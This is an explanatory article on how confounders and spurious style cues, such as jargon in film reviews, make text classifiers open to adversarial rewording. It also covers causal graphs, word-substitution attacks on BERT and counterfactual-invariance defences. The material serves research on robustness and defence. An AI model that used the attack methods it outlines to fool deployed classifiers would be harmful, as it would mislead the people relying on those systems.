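# Confounders and spurious style cues as an adversarial weakness of text classifiers

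## What are confounders, causal graphs and attacks on text classifiers?

A text classifier is a model that assigns a text one of a fixed set of labels, such as positive or negative for a film review, or spam or legitimate for an email. It learns from labelled examples, and it can pick up any regularity that links the texts to the labels, including some that have nothing to do with what the labels mean. Such regularities are a security problem because someone who knows of one can change a text's label by rewording the text without changing its meaning.

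*Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from IMDB film reviews. Professional reviewers tend to use more jargon than other reviewers and to be stricter. Reviews full of jargon are therefore negative more often than others, and a classifier trained on them may learn to treat jargon as a sign of a negative review. An attacker can then add jargon to a positive review, which a human would still read as praise but the classifier may label negative. Zhao and colleagues offer this as an illustration and say only that the extra jargon "might" fool a model.

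The reviewer's profession is a confounder, a factor that influences both the text and its label and so makes them correlate without one causing the other. Jargon is a style cue, a feature of how someone writes rather than what they say. Content is the part of the meaning that determines the true label. Jargon and negative verdicts have a spurious correlation, which holds in the training data even though adding or removing jargon would not change the reviewer's opinion of the film.

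The same failure can occur without an attacker. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, by Feder, Keith and colleagues, describes a classifier that predicts a diagnosis from patients' records at several hospitals. The hospital is the confounder because both how common the condition is and how the records are written, including the boilerplate at the top, vary by hospital. The classifier learns to use formatting, which doesn't help distinguish patients within a hospital, and its accuracy drops at hospitals that were not in the training data.

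### Why training rewards the cue

Training a classifier usually means minimising its average error. For each training text xᵢ with label yᵢ, the classifier f makes a prediction, and a loss function ℓ measures the mismatch between the prediction and the label. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the average loss, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), as small as possible. This average doesn't distinguish words that express the label from words that merely tend to appear alongside it, so if jargon helps to lower the loss, the model will tend to use it. Zhao and colleagues add a second reason why models use such cues, which is that some are easier to extract from a text than its content is.

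Ordinary testing does not catch the problem. Developers usually hold back part of the dataset and measure accuracy on it, assuming that training and test examples are independent and come from the same distribution ("i.i.d."). The held-back reviews contain the same professionals, with the same vocabulary and severity, so the cue works there too. Relying on the cue is hardly a mistake if prediction is the only goal. Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causal Inference in Clinical Research* that yellow fingertips may well predict gum disease, because smokers have both. A dentist could make decent forecasts from fingertips alone, as long as patients did not start cleaning off the stains.

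*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) shows how far a classifier's accuracy can fall when a spurious cue changes. The researchers inserted an artificial cue into the text of AG News, a collection of news articles on four topics. A hidden yes-or-no variable influenced both the topic label and the cue. The cue disagreed with the hidden variable 1% of the time in one half of the training data and 10% of the time in the other. A classifier trained to minimise average error had an accuracy of 0.862 on held-back articles with the same arrangement. When the researchers made the cue disagree with the hidden variable every time and changed nothing else, accuracy fell to 0.244, close to the 0.25 expected from random guessing among four topics.

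That is close to a worst case, because a complete reversal is harsher than most real changes, and inserted tokens only crudely imitate style. The team also trained only a single layer on top of a fixed language model, DistilBERT, so a fully trained model might behave differently. The damage also varied by task. The same kind of reversal reduced accuracy from 0.869 to 0.501 on classifying book reviews as helpful or not, but only from 0.740 to 0.622 on distinguishing thrillers from romances.

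Models don't learn every cue in their training data. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of the word "never" in MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labeled for whether the two sentences contradict each other. The odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when "never" appears. A model trained on MNLI may or may not rely on this association, and finding out requires testing the model itself.

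### What counts as an attack

An adversarial example, for text, is an altered text that keeps its true label for a human reader but changes the classifier's prediction. Zhao and colleagues formally define a set of permitted variants for each text x, all of which a person would label the same way as x. An adversarial example is a variant in that set that the classifier mislabels. If the attack swaps words, the set contains every text that results from replacing words in x with near-synonyms from a fixed list. Even a short review with ten replaceable words and five alternatives for each has 6¹⁰ versions, about 60 million.

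Edits can easily break the condition about the human reader. If an edit turns praise into criticism, the classifier is right to switch its label. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people who tried to fool a sentiment classifier by changing words succeeded about half the time, but independent readers found that only 58% of the successful texts had kept their original sentiment. For the best automated attack, TextFooler, the figure was as high as 93%. The wording of the question put to readers also matters. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) warns against asking whether two passages are "similar", since people may say yes to sentences that share nearly every word but mean different things. It is better to ask whether the change preserves the meaning. A text can also keep its label and still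 look tampered with, so *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) treats validity (whether the label survives) and naturalness (whether the text arouses suspicion) as separate questions. For example, a review filled with jargon could easily keep its label but arouse suspicion.

*Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) divides attacks by whether they change characters, words or sentences. Character-level attacks insert, swap or delete letters, as in a deliberate misspelling. Word-level attacks add, remove or replace words, and sentence-level attacks rewrite the whole sentence. Adding jargon is mostly a word-level change, though changing the register thoroughly would mean rewriting sentences.

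Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker can see the model's internals. HotFlip, a white-box attack reviewed in *destroR* (2025), uses gradients, which show how the loss responds to small changes in the input, to pick the character or word whose replacement would increase the loss most. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit texts and see the model's outputs. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) divides black-box attacks by what the model returns. Some models return a probability for each label, so the attacker can see whether an edit has moved the prediction slightly in the intended direction. Others return only the label, so the attacker has to keep submitting variants until the label changes. According to *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), researchers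 first studied many of these methods on text classifiers and have since applied synonym swaps to models that rank search results.

### Causal graphs

A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly influence which others. Three graphs with three variables each are enough to show where correlations come from.

When air pressure drops, the mercury in a barometer falls, and soon afterwards there is a storm. Air pressure is a common cause of both, so the causal graph is mercury ← pressure → storm, with no arrow between mercury and storm. The two still correlate, and someone who knew nothing about the weather might think the falling mercury causes the storm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) uses this case to introduce confounding, with air pressure as the confounding factor. Among days with the same air pressure, the correlation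 vanishes, and the barometer reading gives no further information about the storm.

In a chain, one variable affects another through a middle variable. On a gas grill, the gas level determines the height of the flame, which determines how well the meat cooks (gas → flame → meat). The gas level and how well the meat cooks are correlated because one affects the other. But if we already know the height of the flame, knowing the gas level doesn't help us predict the result.

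So in both the chain and the common cause, the outer variables correlate, and they stop correlating when the middle one is held fixed. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains, correlations alone are not enough to tell the two graphs apart. One also has to know something about how the data arose. The difference matters in practice because holding the middle variable fixed removes a misleading correlation in the barometer case but hides a real effect in a chain. Glymour (2026), in *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews*, gives the example of exercise, which lowers the risk of heart attack partly by lowering cholesterol. A study that compared only people with equal cholesterol would underestimate the benefit of exercise.

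A collider is a common effect, a variable with two arrows pointing into it. Suppose that ear infections and throat infections are unrelated, and that either can send a person to an ear, nose and throat clinic (ear infection → clinic ← throat infection). The two infections do not correlate in the general population, but they do among the clinic's patients. *Inferring Causal Relationships Between Risk Factors and Outcomes* explains that a patient there who has no ear infection is more likely to have a throat infection, since something brought them in. Looking only at cases with one value of the middle variable creates a correlation here, whereas it removes the barometer correlation.

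The dataset is often already such a subset, without anyone having decided to look at one. Selection here means a correlation created by which cases entered the dataset. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* treats it as a form of collider bias, with presence in the sample as the collider. Glymour's example comes from early data on COVID-19. Tests went disproportionately to people with severe illness, who were in hospital, and to health workers, who tested often because of their exposure. Among the people in the data, health workers were less likely to have severe disease, so working in health care appeared to protect them.

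This can happen in text collections too. Jargon and verdict might be unrelated in a set of reviews, with half of all reviews heavy in jargon and half of both the jargon-heavy and the plain reviews negative. If an archive discards every review that is both plain and positive, all the remaining plain reviews are negative, but only half of the jargon-heavy ones are. Jargon would then be a useful sign of a *positive* verdict for a classifier trained on the archive, even though there is no confounder.

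### Back-door paths and interventions

A back-door path is a route in a causal graph that links two variables through a common cause. If the question is how X affects Y, the path starts with an arrow pointing into X, hence the name. It can add a correlation between X and Y that doesn't come from X's effect on Y. Glymour recounts a 1986 comparison of two kidney-stone treatments in which a back-door path reversed the result. Open surgery cleared 93.1% of small stones, against 86.7% for a newer, less invasive procedure, and 73.0% of large stones, against 68.8%. Yet over all patients together, the newer procedure did better, 82.6% to 78.0%, because doctors had mostly given it to patients with small stones, which are easier to clear. The back-door path is treatment ← stone size → success.

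An intervention, written do(x), sets a variable to the value x and overrides whatever normally determines it. In a causal graph, it removes every arrow that points into the variable and keeps the rest. P(y | x) is the probability of y among cases where x happened to occur, while P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y if someone makes x occur.

The two probabilities can differ widely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causal models gives the example of a woman called Cheryl, who has a potassium deficiency on 20% of days. On those days she eats a banana with probability 0.9 and gets a migraine with probability 0.9. On other days each probability is 0.1. The deficiency causes both, and the bananas have no effect on her migraines. But on days when she eats a banana, she is probably deficient (the chance is about 69%), so P(migraine | banana) is about 0.65, against 0.12 on days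 without one. If she instead decides to eat a banana regardless of her potassium level, her chance of being deficient stays at 20%, and P(migraine | do(banana)) is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. The probability is also 0.26 if she deliberately goes without one.

The two calculations differ only in the weight they give the deficiency. If k is the confounder, P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, k) P(k | x), whereas P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, k) P(k), provided that k accounts for every back-door path. Setting x, unlike observing it, gives no information about k, so the second sum uses P(k) instead of P(k | x).

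Similarly, jargon in an unaltered film review is evidence about the reviewer, and so, indirectly, about the verdict. Inserting jargon afterwards is an intervention that doesn't change the reviewer's opinion. A classifier trained to minimise average error approximates P(y | x) and applies that estimate to original and altered reviews alike. Zhao and colleagues' defence averages predictions over random noise to try to make the classifier approximate P(y | do(x)) instead.

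## How does a correlation between style and label give an attacker an opening?

Zhao and colleagues represent the jargon example as a causal graph with four variables. X is the text, Y is its label, C is its content, and N is a set of style variables that an attacker can manipulate without changing the content. N influences both the text and the label, which creates the path X ← N → Y. This path helps prediction when new texts resemble the training data, but an attacker can exploit it to cause a wrong prediction by changing the style while keeping C the same.

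The argument fails if the classifier ignores the cue, or if nobody can change the cue without also changing the content.

### Why a classifier uses jargon at all

Classifiers interpret content imperfectly, partly because irony and faint praise are ambiguous. In ambiguous cases, jargon that correlates with the label helps them predict it. A classifier that interpreted content perfectly would gain nothing from jargon.

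Zhao and colleagues' point that some cues are easier to extract than content has some support in research on "simplicity bias", the tendency of neural networks to favour simple functions over complex ones. *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve* (Tiwari and Shenoy, 2023) describes networks that depend too much on simple, weakly predictive features and neglect complex features that predict better. Its method suppresses easily computed features in a network's lower layers so that the higher layers have to use richer ones. This brought a relative gain of 11.4% on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that image classifiers tend to get wrong. Since these tests used images, they support the claim about jargon only by analogy.

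*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) explains the same tendency as a trade-off between the bits needed to describe the rule a model has learned and the bits needed to describe the labels that rule fails to predict. Suppose a rule based on content takes 10,000 more bits to describe than a rule based on jargon, but saves half a bit per review because it predicts better. The content rule then gives a shorter total description only if there are more than 20,000 reviews. On a partly artificial benchmark, neural networks moved from simple to complex features in the same order as an ideal compressor would. On this account, a classifier trained on a small dataset is more likely to rely on the shortcut.

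A network can use both simple and complex features, though. In the experiments of *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023), complex features kept some of their predictive power even when simple ones were present. A classifier that relies on jargon may therefore still use content, as the following example assumes.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical archive of 1,000 film reviews, professionals wrote 400. Of those 400, 75% are negative and 80% use jargon. Of the other 600, 35% are negative and 10% use jargon. Within each group, jargon is equally common in positive and negative reviews, so it doesn't help predict the verdict once we know whether a professional wrote the review.

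| Reviewers | Jargon, negative | Jargon, positive | Plain, negative | Plain, positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 240 | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| Others | 21 | 39 | 189 | 351 |
| All | 261 | 119 | 249 | 371 |

In the whole archive, 261 of the 380 reviews with jargon (about 69%) are negative, compared with 249 of the 620 plain ones (about 40%). A classifier that used only the presence of jargon would label 632 of the 1,000 reviews correctly, whereas one that always answered "negative" would label 510 correctly.

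Back-door adjustment, which weights each group by its share of the whole archive, removes the difference. It gives 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.51, whether or not a review contains jargon. The unadjusted figures differ because professionals wrote 84% of the reviews with jargon and only 13% of the plain ones.

Now let the classifier use content as well, and assume that jargon and content are independent given the label. Bayes' rule then says that

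odds(positive | content, style) = odds(positive | content) × P(style | positive) / P(style | negative).

Jargon appears in 24.3% of positive reviews and 51.2% of negative ones, so it multiplies the odds of a positive label by about 0.47. Plain style appears in 75.7% of positive reviews and 48.8% of negative ones, so it multiplies the odds by about 1.55.

Suppose a positive review's content alone makes it 60% likely to be positive, which is odds of 1.5. Plain style raises the odds to 2.33, or 70%. Jargon lowers them to 0.71, or 42%, and the classifier labels the review negative. Removing jargon can cause the opposite error. A negative review whose content alone gives it a 45% chance of being positive scores 28% with jargon and 56% without it, so removing the jargon makes the classifier label it positive.

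Adding jargon can't flip the prediction for every review. If the content alone gives a 90% chance of a positive label, jargon lowers it only to 81%. Switching from plain style to jargon changes the prediction only when the content alone gives a chance between 39% and 68%. Below that range the classifier predicts "negative" even in plain style, and above it the classifier predicts "positive" even with jargon. If the content alone nearly always gives a probability near 0% or 100%, few reviews fall within the range, so the attacker can flip few predictions.

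An attacker who can change several cues can flip a wider range of reviews. Suppose two other cues, perhaps long sentences and references to older films, are each as informative as jargon, and all three are independent given the label. Changing all three flips any review whose content alone gives a probability between 21% and 90%. The review at 60% now scores 85% without the cues and 14% with them.

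That calculation overstates what the attacker can do if all the cues come from the same confounder. Jargon, long sentences and references to older films may all be signs that a professional wrote the review, in which case the evidence they provide overlaps. Even certainty that the author is a professional would only multiply the odds of a positive label by 0.35, and certainty that the author is not would multiply them by 1.93. If the classifier combined the cues correctly, changing them could therefore flip the label only when the rest of the review put the probability of a positive label between 34% and 74%, however many cues the attacker changed. The attacker could flip labels outside that range if the classifier counted each cue as separate evidence, or if the cues came from several unrelated confounders.

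### The jargon changes but the reviewer doesn't

Zhao and colleagues use N for the confounder, but in their film example they also use it for the jargon itself. This blurs the difference between the reviewer's profession, which is the confounder, and jargon, which is only a trace the profession leaves in the text. Read literally, N → Y would mean that jargon influences the verdict. If it did, adding jargon could make a review negative, and the classifier might be right to change its answer.

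Let K be the reviewer's profession and S the jargon, with K → Y and K → S → X, where Y is the true label and X is the text. The attacker changes S directly and leaves K alone, so the true label does not change, but the classifier still treats jargon as evidence about the reviewer.

Researchers who study strategic classification, in which people adapt to a classifier to get a better result, make a similar distinction. *Discovering Optimal Scoring Mechanisms in Causal Strategic Prediction* (2023) gives the conditions for such adaptation to count purely as gaming. The features that people change must not cause the label, directly or indirectly. They can share a cause with the label, but only if nobody can change that cause. In the film example, people can change the jargon but not who wrote the review.

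*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) defines gaming as a response that changes the prediction but not the label, and improvement as one that changes both. One example is a software company that screens job applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects. If skilled programmers contribute more but contributing teaches them nothing, an applicant who contributes more is gaming the classifier. If contributing builds skill, the same applicant becomes a better programmer. In both cases, the company sees the same rise in contributions and the classifier's score rises equally.

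In their model, a person with features x chooses the change a that maximises f(x + a) − c(a; x), the classifier's output minus the cost of the change. Improvement is the average label after everyone has responded minus the average label before. If it is above zero, the classifier encourages improvement; otherwise, it encourages gaming. For a film studio that wants favourable predictions, removing jargon from existing reviews would be gaming, whereas making a better film would change the reviewers' opinions as well as the predictions. Rewording is much cheaper, so a classifier that responds to jargon gives the studio an incentive to reword reviews instead of making a better film.

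A classifier that uses only features that don't cause the label can still encourage improvement rather than gaming. Miller and colleagues show this with a causal chain X → Y → Z, in which Y is the label and the classifier uses only Z. If changing X and Z together takes less effort than changing Z alone, people will change X as well, and Y improves. For example, an applicant might find it easier to pick up a field's vocabulary by learning the field than by memorising a word list. Telling gaming from improvement therefore requires knowing how much effort these changes take, as well as the causal graph. Miller and colleagues also prove that designing a classifier that encourages improvement is, in general, as hard as discovering the causal structure.

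Later research allows manipulation and real improvement to occur together. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) allows true outcomes to change when people modify their features, and focuses on keeping the classifier accurate when they do. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) does not require features to be sorted into causal and non-causal ones in advance. In its model, a change can be a manipulation or bring a real improvement with some probability, and the classifier in use partly determines which changes count as manipulation.

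Research on text attacks avoids most of this difficulty by counting only edits that preserve the label. That is reasonable when the label is a reviewer's verdict on a film, because adding a few technical terms doesn't change the verdict. It is less safe when the label describes the author. If a classifier judges from a cover letter whether an applicant knows a field, new jargon in the letter might come from a thesaurus, which leaves the correct label unchanged, or from a year of study, which may change it.

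### How an attack differs from ordinary drift

The link between jargon and verdicts can also change without an attacker. A site might attract more professionals, or its professionals might become more lenient. In the archive above, the simplest classifier, which labels every review with jargon negative and every plain one positive, is right 63.2% of the time. If the share of professionals doubles to 80% and nothing else changes, its accuracy rises only to 64.4%. If instead the share of professionals' reviews that are negative falls from 75% to 25%, its accuracy falls to 51.2%.

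An attacker can do much more damage than drift. Adding jargon to every plain positive review lowers accuracy to 26.1%, because the classifier is then right only about the negative reviews that already had jargon. If the attacker also removes the jargon from those, accuracy falls to zero. Drift changes how common each kind of review is, which sometimes helps the classifier, whereas an attacker chooses for each review whether to add or remove jargon so that the classifier gets it wrong.

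An attacker can also write reviews outside the range of the training data. The archive already contains 119 positive reviews with some jargon, but an attacker could use far more jargon than any professional would, or combine it with the breathless tone of a fan. The training data are then little help in predicting what the classifier will do, and the percentages in the worked example no longer apply.

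Zhao and colleagues attacked BERT, a widely used language model, by searching for the most damaging word substitutions in IMDB reviews. They allowed any number of substitutions per review and didn't use a language model to check whether the result read naturally. BERT's accuracy fell from more than 92% to 5.68%. Guessing between two labels would give about 50%, so the attack must have steered the model towards wrong answers rather than just removing useful information. The search replaced any words that helped the attack, whether or not they were style cues. The result therefore shows how far worst-case accuracy can fall below ordinary test accuracy, but not how much of the gap comes from confounding.

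An attacker has to preserve the true label when editing a text. This restriction doesn't apply to drift, which can bring in new films, topics and ways of expressing an opinion.

### Do expert reviewers use more jargon and judge more harshly?

Zhao and colleagues didn't measure whether jargon correlates with ratings in IMDB, and none of their attacks specifically added jargon. For their example to hold in real data, experts must use more jargon and give more negative verdicts than other reviewers. If both groups were negative equally often, jargon would be strong evidence that a reviewer was an expert but wouldn't help predict the verdict.

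Expert reviewers write differently from lay reviewers. Jiang and Diesner (2016), in *Says Who…?*, trained a classifier to tell expert from lay reviews of 20 documentaries, using 723 reviews of each kind. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 90.7%. Expert reviews averaged 362 words, compared with 107 for lay reviews, and their sentences were almost twice as long. Two people who reread 62 misclassified reviews named film jargon as one mark of an expert.

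Parts of speech were more revealing than vocabulary, though. Alone, they gave an F1 score of 91.3%, compared with 73.9% for individual words. Experts used more nouns, and lay reviewers more verbs and adjectives. Zhao and colleagues suggest in passing that strict professionals might also favour particular sentence structures, and on this evidence syntax may be a better example than jargon. However, Jiang and Diesner took the expert reviews mainly from newspapers and the lay ones from Amazon. They argue that the source doesn't explain the differences, but newspapers have editors and house styles, so some of what looks like expertise may come from the place of publication.

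Professional and amateur reviews can differ little in vocabulary. Zaras (2022), in *Precariousness and Adaptability in Creative Industries*, counted terms of "art discourse" such as "genre", "irony" and "metaphor" in 3,160 newspaper reviews and 11,919 amateur reviews from IMDb, and found that the newspaper critics used them only slightly more often. The word list is an imperfect measure of jargon, because it includes "brilliant" and "genius", which express a verdict. The amateur reviews were also the ones that IMDb users had voted most helpful, so they may be closer to professional writing than most. *Writing about films*, a study of a film review site, likewise found that the more often people post, the more their reviews resemble professional criticism.

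A small gap in jargon use would give the attacker very little opportunity. If 50% of professionals and 40% of others used jargon, and the rest of the worked example stayed the same, adding jargon would flip the label only for reviews whose content alone gives a probability between 48% and 52%.

The evidence on reviewers' severity is stronger but less simple than the example suggests. Jonathan Plucker and colleagues compared ratings of 680 films and found that professional critics were the harshest, followed by amateur critics on film websites, while students were the most generous (summarised in Jarrett, 2009, *Do professional movie critics evaluate films the same way as the rest of us?*). Bondi, Rossi and Stevens examined more than 9,000 films on IMDb with over 650 million ratings and found that the site's 1,000 most active users scored 98% of the films lower than the average user did (*Research: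 How Top Reviewers Skew Online Ratings*, 2025). These users are experienced but not necessarily professional.

McAuley and Leskovec (2013), in *From Amateurs to Connoisseurs*, found no significant difference between the average ratings of beginners and experts in more than 15 million reviews of beer, wine, food and films. Their model inferred each person's experience from how their ratings changed over time. On most of the review sites they studied, experts gave lower ratings than beginners to poorly rated products and higher ratings to highly rated ones.

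Part of the disagreement may come from which films people choose. In *The Good, the Bad and the Picky*, Bondi and colleagues also found that experienced users tend to watch better films. These users can therefore judge each film more strictly than other viewers do and still give similar ratings on average, which is why the article treats both tendencies together. A classifier trained on reviews of many films learns only the net effect, so strictness towards individual films doesn't guarantee that jargon will correlate with negative labels across the dataset.

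Experts may also differ in how strongly they express themselves. *Reviewing Experts' Restraint from Extremes and its Impact on Service Providers* reports that experienced reviewers on TripAdvisor, Qunar and Yelp avoid extreme ratings and express more moderate sentiment in their texts. This is in tension with McAuley and Leskovec's finding, though the products differ. *Emotionally Numb* (Rocklage, Rucker and Nordgren, 2021) found, in data on more than 700,000 consumers, that emotion became less intense as expertise grew, including about films. If experts' verdicts are harder to infer from their wording, more of their reviews would fall in the uncertain range where a style cue can decide the prediction. The worked example omits this effect because it treats jargon and content as independent given the label.

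Expertise can also affect the label through the star rating, which many datasets use as a substitute for a human judgement of the text. *Fault of Our Stars* (Abaiyan, Sutharsan and colleagues, 2026) compared stars with the sentiment of the text in 16,156 reviews of tourist attractions in Sri Lanka. The two disagreed in 18.6% of cases, and reviewers with more than 100 contributions were 1.97 times as likely as novices to write a mismatched review. The most common mismatch was a positive text with a middling rating, which made up 27.4% of novices' mismatches and 40.4% of experts'. The reviewer's habits thus influence the label even when the content is the same, much as the arrow N → Y requires. But the sentiment was measured by a language model that classified only about 83% of 300 hand-labelled reviews correctly. Some of the mismatches must therefore be the model's errors, and it may make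 more of them on experts' prose.

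## What does a causal graph reveal about the correlation?

In the archive of 1,000 film reviews, 69% of the reviews with jargon and 40% of the plain ones are negative, because professionals use more jargon and judge more harshly. The same figures could arise without any professionals. Suppose a website starts with 371 reviews of each of four kinds: negative with jargon, positive with jargon, plain negative and plain positive. Jargon and verdict are then unrelated. The site later deletes 110 of the negative reviews with jargon, 252 of the positive ones with jargon and 122 of the plain negative ones. This leaves the same counts as in the original archive (261, 119, 249 and 371), but the correlation now comes from selection instead of a confounder.

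These counts don't distinguish the two archives, but the difference can matter to anyone who wants a classifier to ignore a cue. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) shows that the right way to train the classifier depends on where the correlation came from and on whether the text causes the label or vice versa.

### Dividing a text by what influences it

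Veitch and colleagues start from stress tests, in which a developer changes something irrelevant in a text and checks whether the prediction changes. For example, a sentiment classifier should give the same prediction for "tasty Mexican food" and "tasty Indian food". Let Z be the irrelevant factor, and let X(z) be the text that would have existed if Z had taken the value z and everything else had stayed the same. A classifier f is counterfactually invariant to Z if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′.

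If Z is whether the reviewer uses jargon, an invariant classifier gives the jargon-heavy and plain versions of each review the same score. An attacker who could only add or remove jargon could not change that score, though other edits might still cause the classifier to misclassify the review.

The authors divide the text X into three parts. Z does not influence the first, here called the Z-free part. The Y-free part has no causal link with the label Y, though Z may influence it. The mixed part has causal links with both Y and Z. In a film review, "I nearly fell asleep" might belong to the Z-free part, because a reviewer could write it whether or not the rest of the review uses jargon. A neutral term such as "tracking shot" would belong to the Y-free part, and "overexposed" to the mixed part, since it is a technical term that also expresses a complaint.

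The method doesn't require anyone to sort real words this way. It needs only the causal relationships, since the authors consider it hopeless to list every topic, tone and writing habit that might matter. They prove that a Z-free part exists whenever Z is discrete, and that a classifier is invariant exactly when it uses only that part.

### Labels that come after the text and labels that come before it

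In the causal direction, the text causes the label. In the paper's example, a shopping site wants to predict whether readers will find a product review helpful. Readers vote after reading the review, so the text influences the votes. Z is the review's sentiment, and the prediction should not change when "Great shoes!" becomes "Bad shoes!".

Sentiment and helpfulness can still correlate in two ways. First, enthusiastic reviewers may write longer, more detailed reviews, which really are more helpful. This correlation comes from the mixed part of the text. Second, the type of product may be a confounder. Books may attract more positive reviews than other products, and book buyers may be quicker to mark any review as helpful.

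In the anti-causal direction, the label causes the text. An example is predicting a reviewer's star rating for a film from the text of the review, where Z is the film's genre. The reviewer's opinion shapes the review, and the prediction should not change when the text mentions Hugh Grant, known for romances, instead of the comedian Adam Sandler. Confounding can link genre and rating, because fans of romantic comedies may give higher ratings to all films than horror fans do. Selection can also link them. If the dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and only excellent horror films attract that many, horror films in the dataset will have better ratings than horror films in general.

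The text can also create a link between genre and rating. Suppose Sandler tends to appear in good comedies but in bad films of other genres. His name is a common effect of genre and quality, called a collider, so genre helps predict the rating among reviews that mention him.

Not all of these links are clearly spurious, and Veitch and colleagues leave it to the developer to decide whether a classifier may use genre. They define the association between Y and Z as purely spurious if the rest of the text gives no further information about Y to someone who already knows Z and the Z-free part. In the jargon example, words like "overexposed" would violate this condition because they help to reveal the verdict even to someone who knows that the reviewer uses jargon and has read the Z-free part.

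### The conditions that an invariant classifier must meet

We cannot observe what the same reviewer would have written with a different value of Z, so we cannot directly confirm invariance from ordinary data. But an invariant classifier uses only the Z-free part, so any independence from Z that holds for that part must also hold for the classifier's scores. The causal graph determines which independence holds. The paper's Theorem 3.2 covers three cases, where ⊥ means "is statistically independent of".

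| Direction | Source of the correlation between Y and Z | Condition on the score f(X) |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-causal (label → text) | Confounding or selection | f(X) ⊥ Z among texts with the same label |
| Causal (text → label) | Confounding, without selection | f(X) ⊥ Z overall |
| Causal (text → label) | Selection, without confounding, and purely spurious | f(X) ⊥ Z among texts with the same label |

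The proof depends on the paths between the Z-free part and Z. Holding the middle variable of a path fixed blocks the path if that variable is a link in a chain or a common cause, but opens it if the variable is a collider.

With anti-causal labels and a confounder, the route is Z-free part ← Y ← confounder → Z. Genre (Z) correlates with the Z-free part only through the rating (Y), so the correlation disappears among reviews with the same rating. With selection instead of a confounder, the route ends in Y → selection ← Z, but it still passes through Y, so holding the rating fixed blocks it too.

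With causal labels and a confounder, the route is Z-free part → Y ← confounder → Z. Y is a collider, which blocks the route, so the Z-free part and Z are independent. Looking only at reviews with the same label would create a correlation between them. For instance, among reviews that readers marked as helpful, those with little useful content probably got their votes for another reason, such as being about books, and book reviews are more positive.

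With causal labels and selection, the route is Z-free part → Y → selection ← Z. Selection is a collider, and the route is open because the dataset contains only selected texts. Fixing Y closes it. If the mixed part had its own effect on the label, fixing Y would also open a second route, Z-free part → Y ← mixed part ← Z. The theorem therefore requires a purely spurious association here, so that the mixed part has no such effect. If causal labels come with both confounding and selection, none of the three cases applies.

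Research on fairness uses the same conditions under other names. If Z is a person's race or sex, independence from Z overall is called "demographic parity" and independence given the label is called "equalized odds". *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) shows that invariance to Z is equivalent to demographic parity when the problem is measurement error, to equalized odds when selection into the data depended on the label, and to calibration when selection depended on the predictors. Calibration means that people with the same score have the same chance of a positive label, regardless of group.

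### Jargon in film reviews

To apply the theorem to the film archive, let Z be the jargon. The reviewer's profession can't be Z because it influences the verdict, and in the anti-causal graph Z and the verdict correlate only through a common cause or selection.

If reviewers set their ratings before writing, the labels are anti-causal, meaning that the ratings influence the text. Requiring a classifier to call equal shares of jargon-heavy and plain reviews negative is a poor test of whether it ignores jargon. Since 69% of the jargon-heavy reviews and 40% of the plain ones are negative, a classifier that identified every verdict correctly would fail. To pass, a classifier would have to mislabel at least 108 of the 1,000 reviews, for example by calling only 40% of the jargon-heavy reviews negative.

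The right condition compares reviews with the same true label. Among the 510 negative reviews, the 261 with jargon should have the same distribution of scores as the 249 without it. Likewise, the 119 positive reviews with jargon should have the same distribution as the 371 without it. A perfect classifier meets this condition, but one that looks only at jargon fails it completely, because it labels all of the 261 negative and none of the 249.

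Now suppose that readers assign the labels, and that some of the reviews come from a film-school site where people write with more jargon and readers label any text more harshly. The site is then a confounder. As long as the opinions in the reviews don't differ between sites, the overall condition is correct, and the classifier should give jargon-heavy and plain reviews the same distribution of scores. The label then depends partly on who read the review, and style is the only clue to that in the text.

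Readers might instead recognise that professionals write harsher reviews. In that case the reviewer's profession makes content correlate with jargon, and the overall condition again throws away real information. Veitch and colleagues rule this case out in their causal graph by assuming that no common cause links the Z-free part to Z. They call this assumption their paper's main limitation and warn that where it fails, their method discards more information than it needs to. A similar problem could affect author-set ratings. If experts write with less emotion, as Rocklage and colleagues found, content and jargon correlate even among reviews with the same verdict.

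*Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) shows that, more generally, an invariant classifier's scores must be independent of Z given any set of variables that blocks every non-causal route between Z and the scores. In the film archive, the reviewer's profession blocks these routes, regardless of who assigns the labels. Among both professionals and other reviewers, jargon-heavy and plain reviews are equally often negative, so requiring equal scores for the two styles within each group does not reduce accuracy. Applying the rule this way requires a record of who wrote each review, and profession must be the only common cause.

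### Turning a condition into a penalty

Developers can push a classifier towards one of these conditions by adding a penalty to the training loss. Veitch and colleagues minimise

average loss + λ × penalty,

where λ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the distance between two distributions that is zero when they are identical. It is based on the largest difference in average value that any function from a chosen family shows between the two sets of scores. The marginal penalty compares the scores of all texts with Z = 0 to those of all texts with Z = 1. The conditional penalty makes that comparison separately for each label and adds the results.

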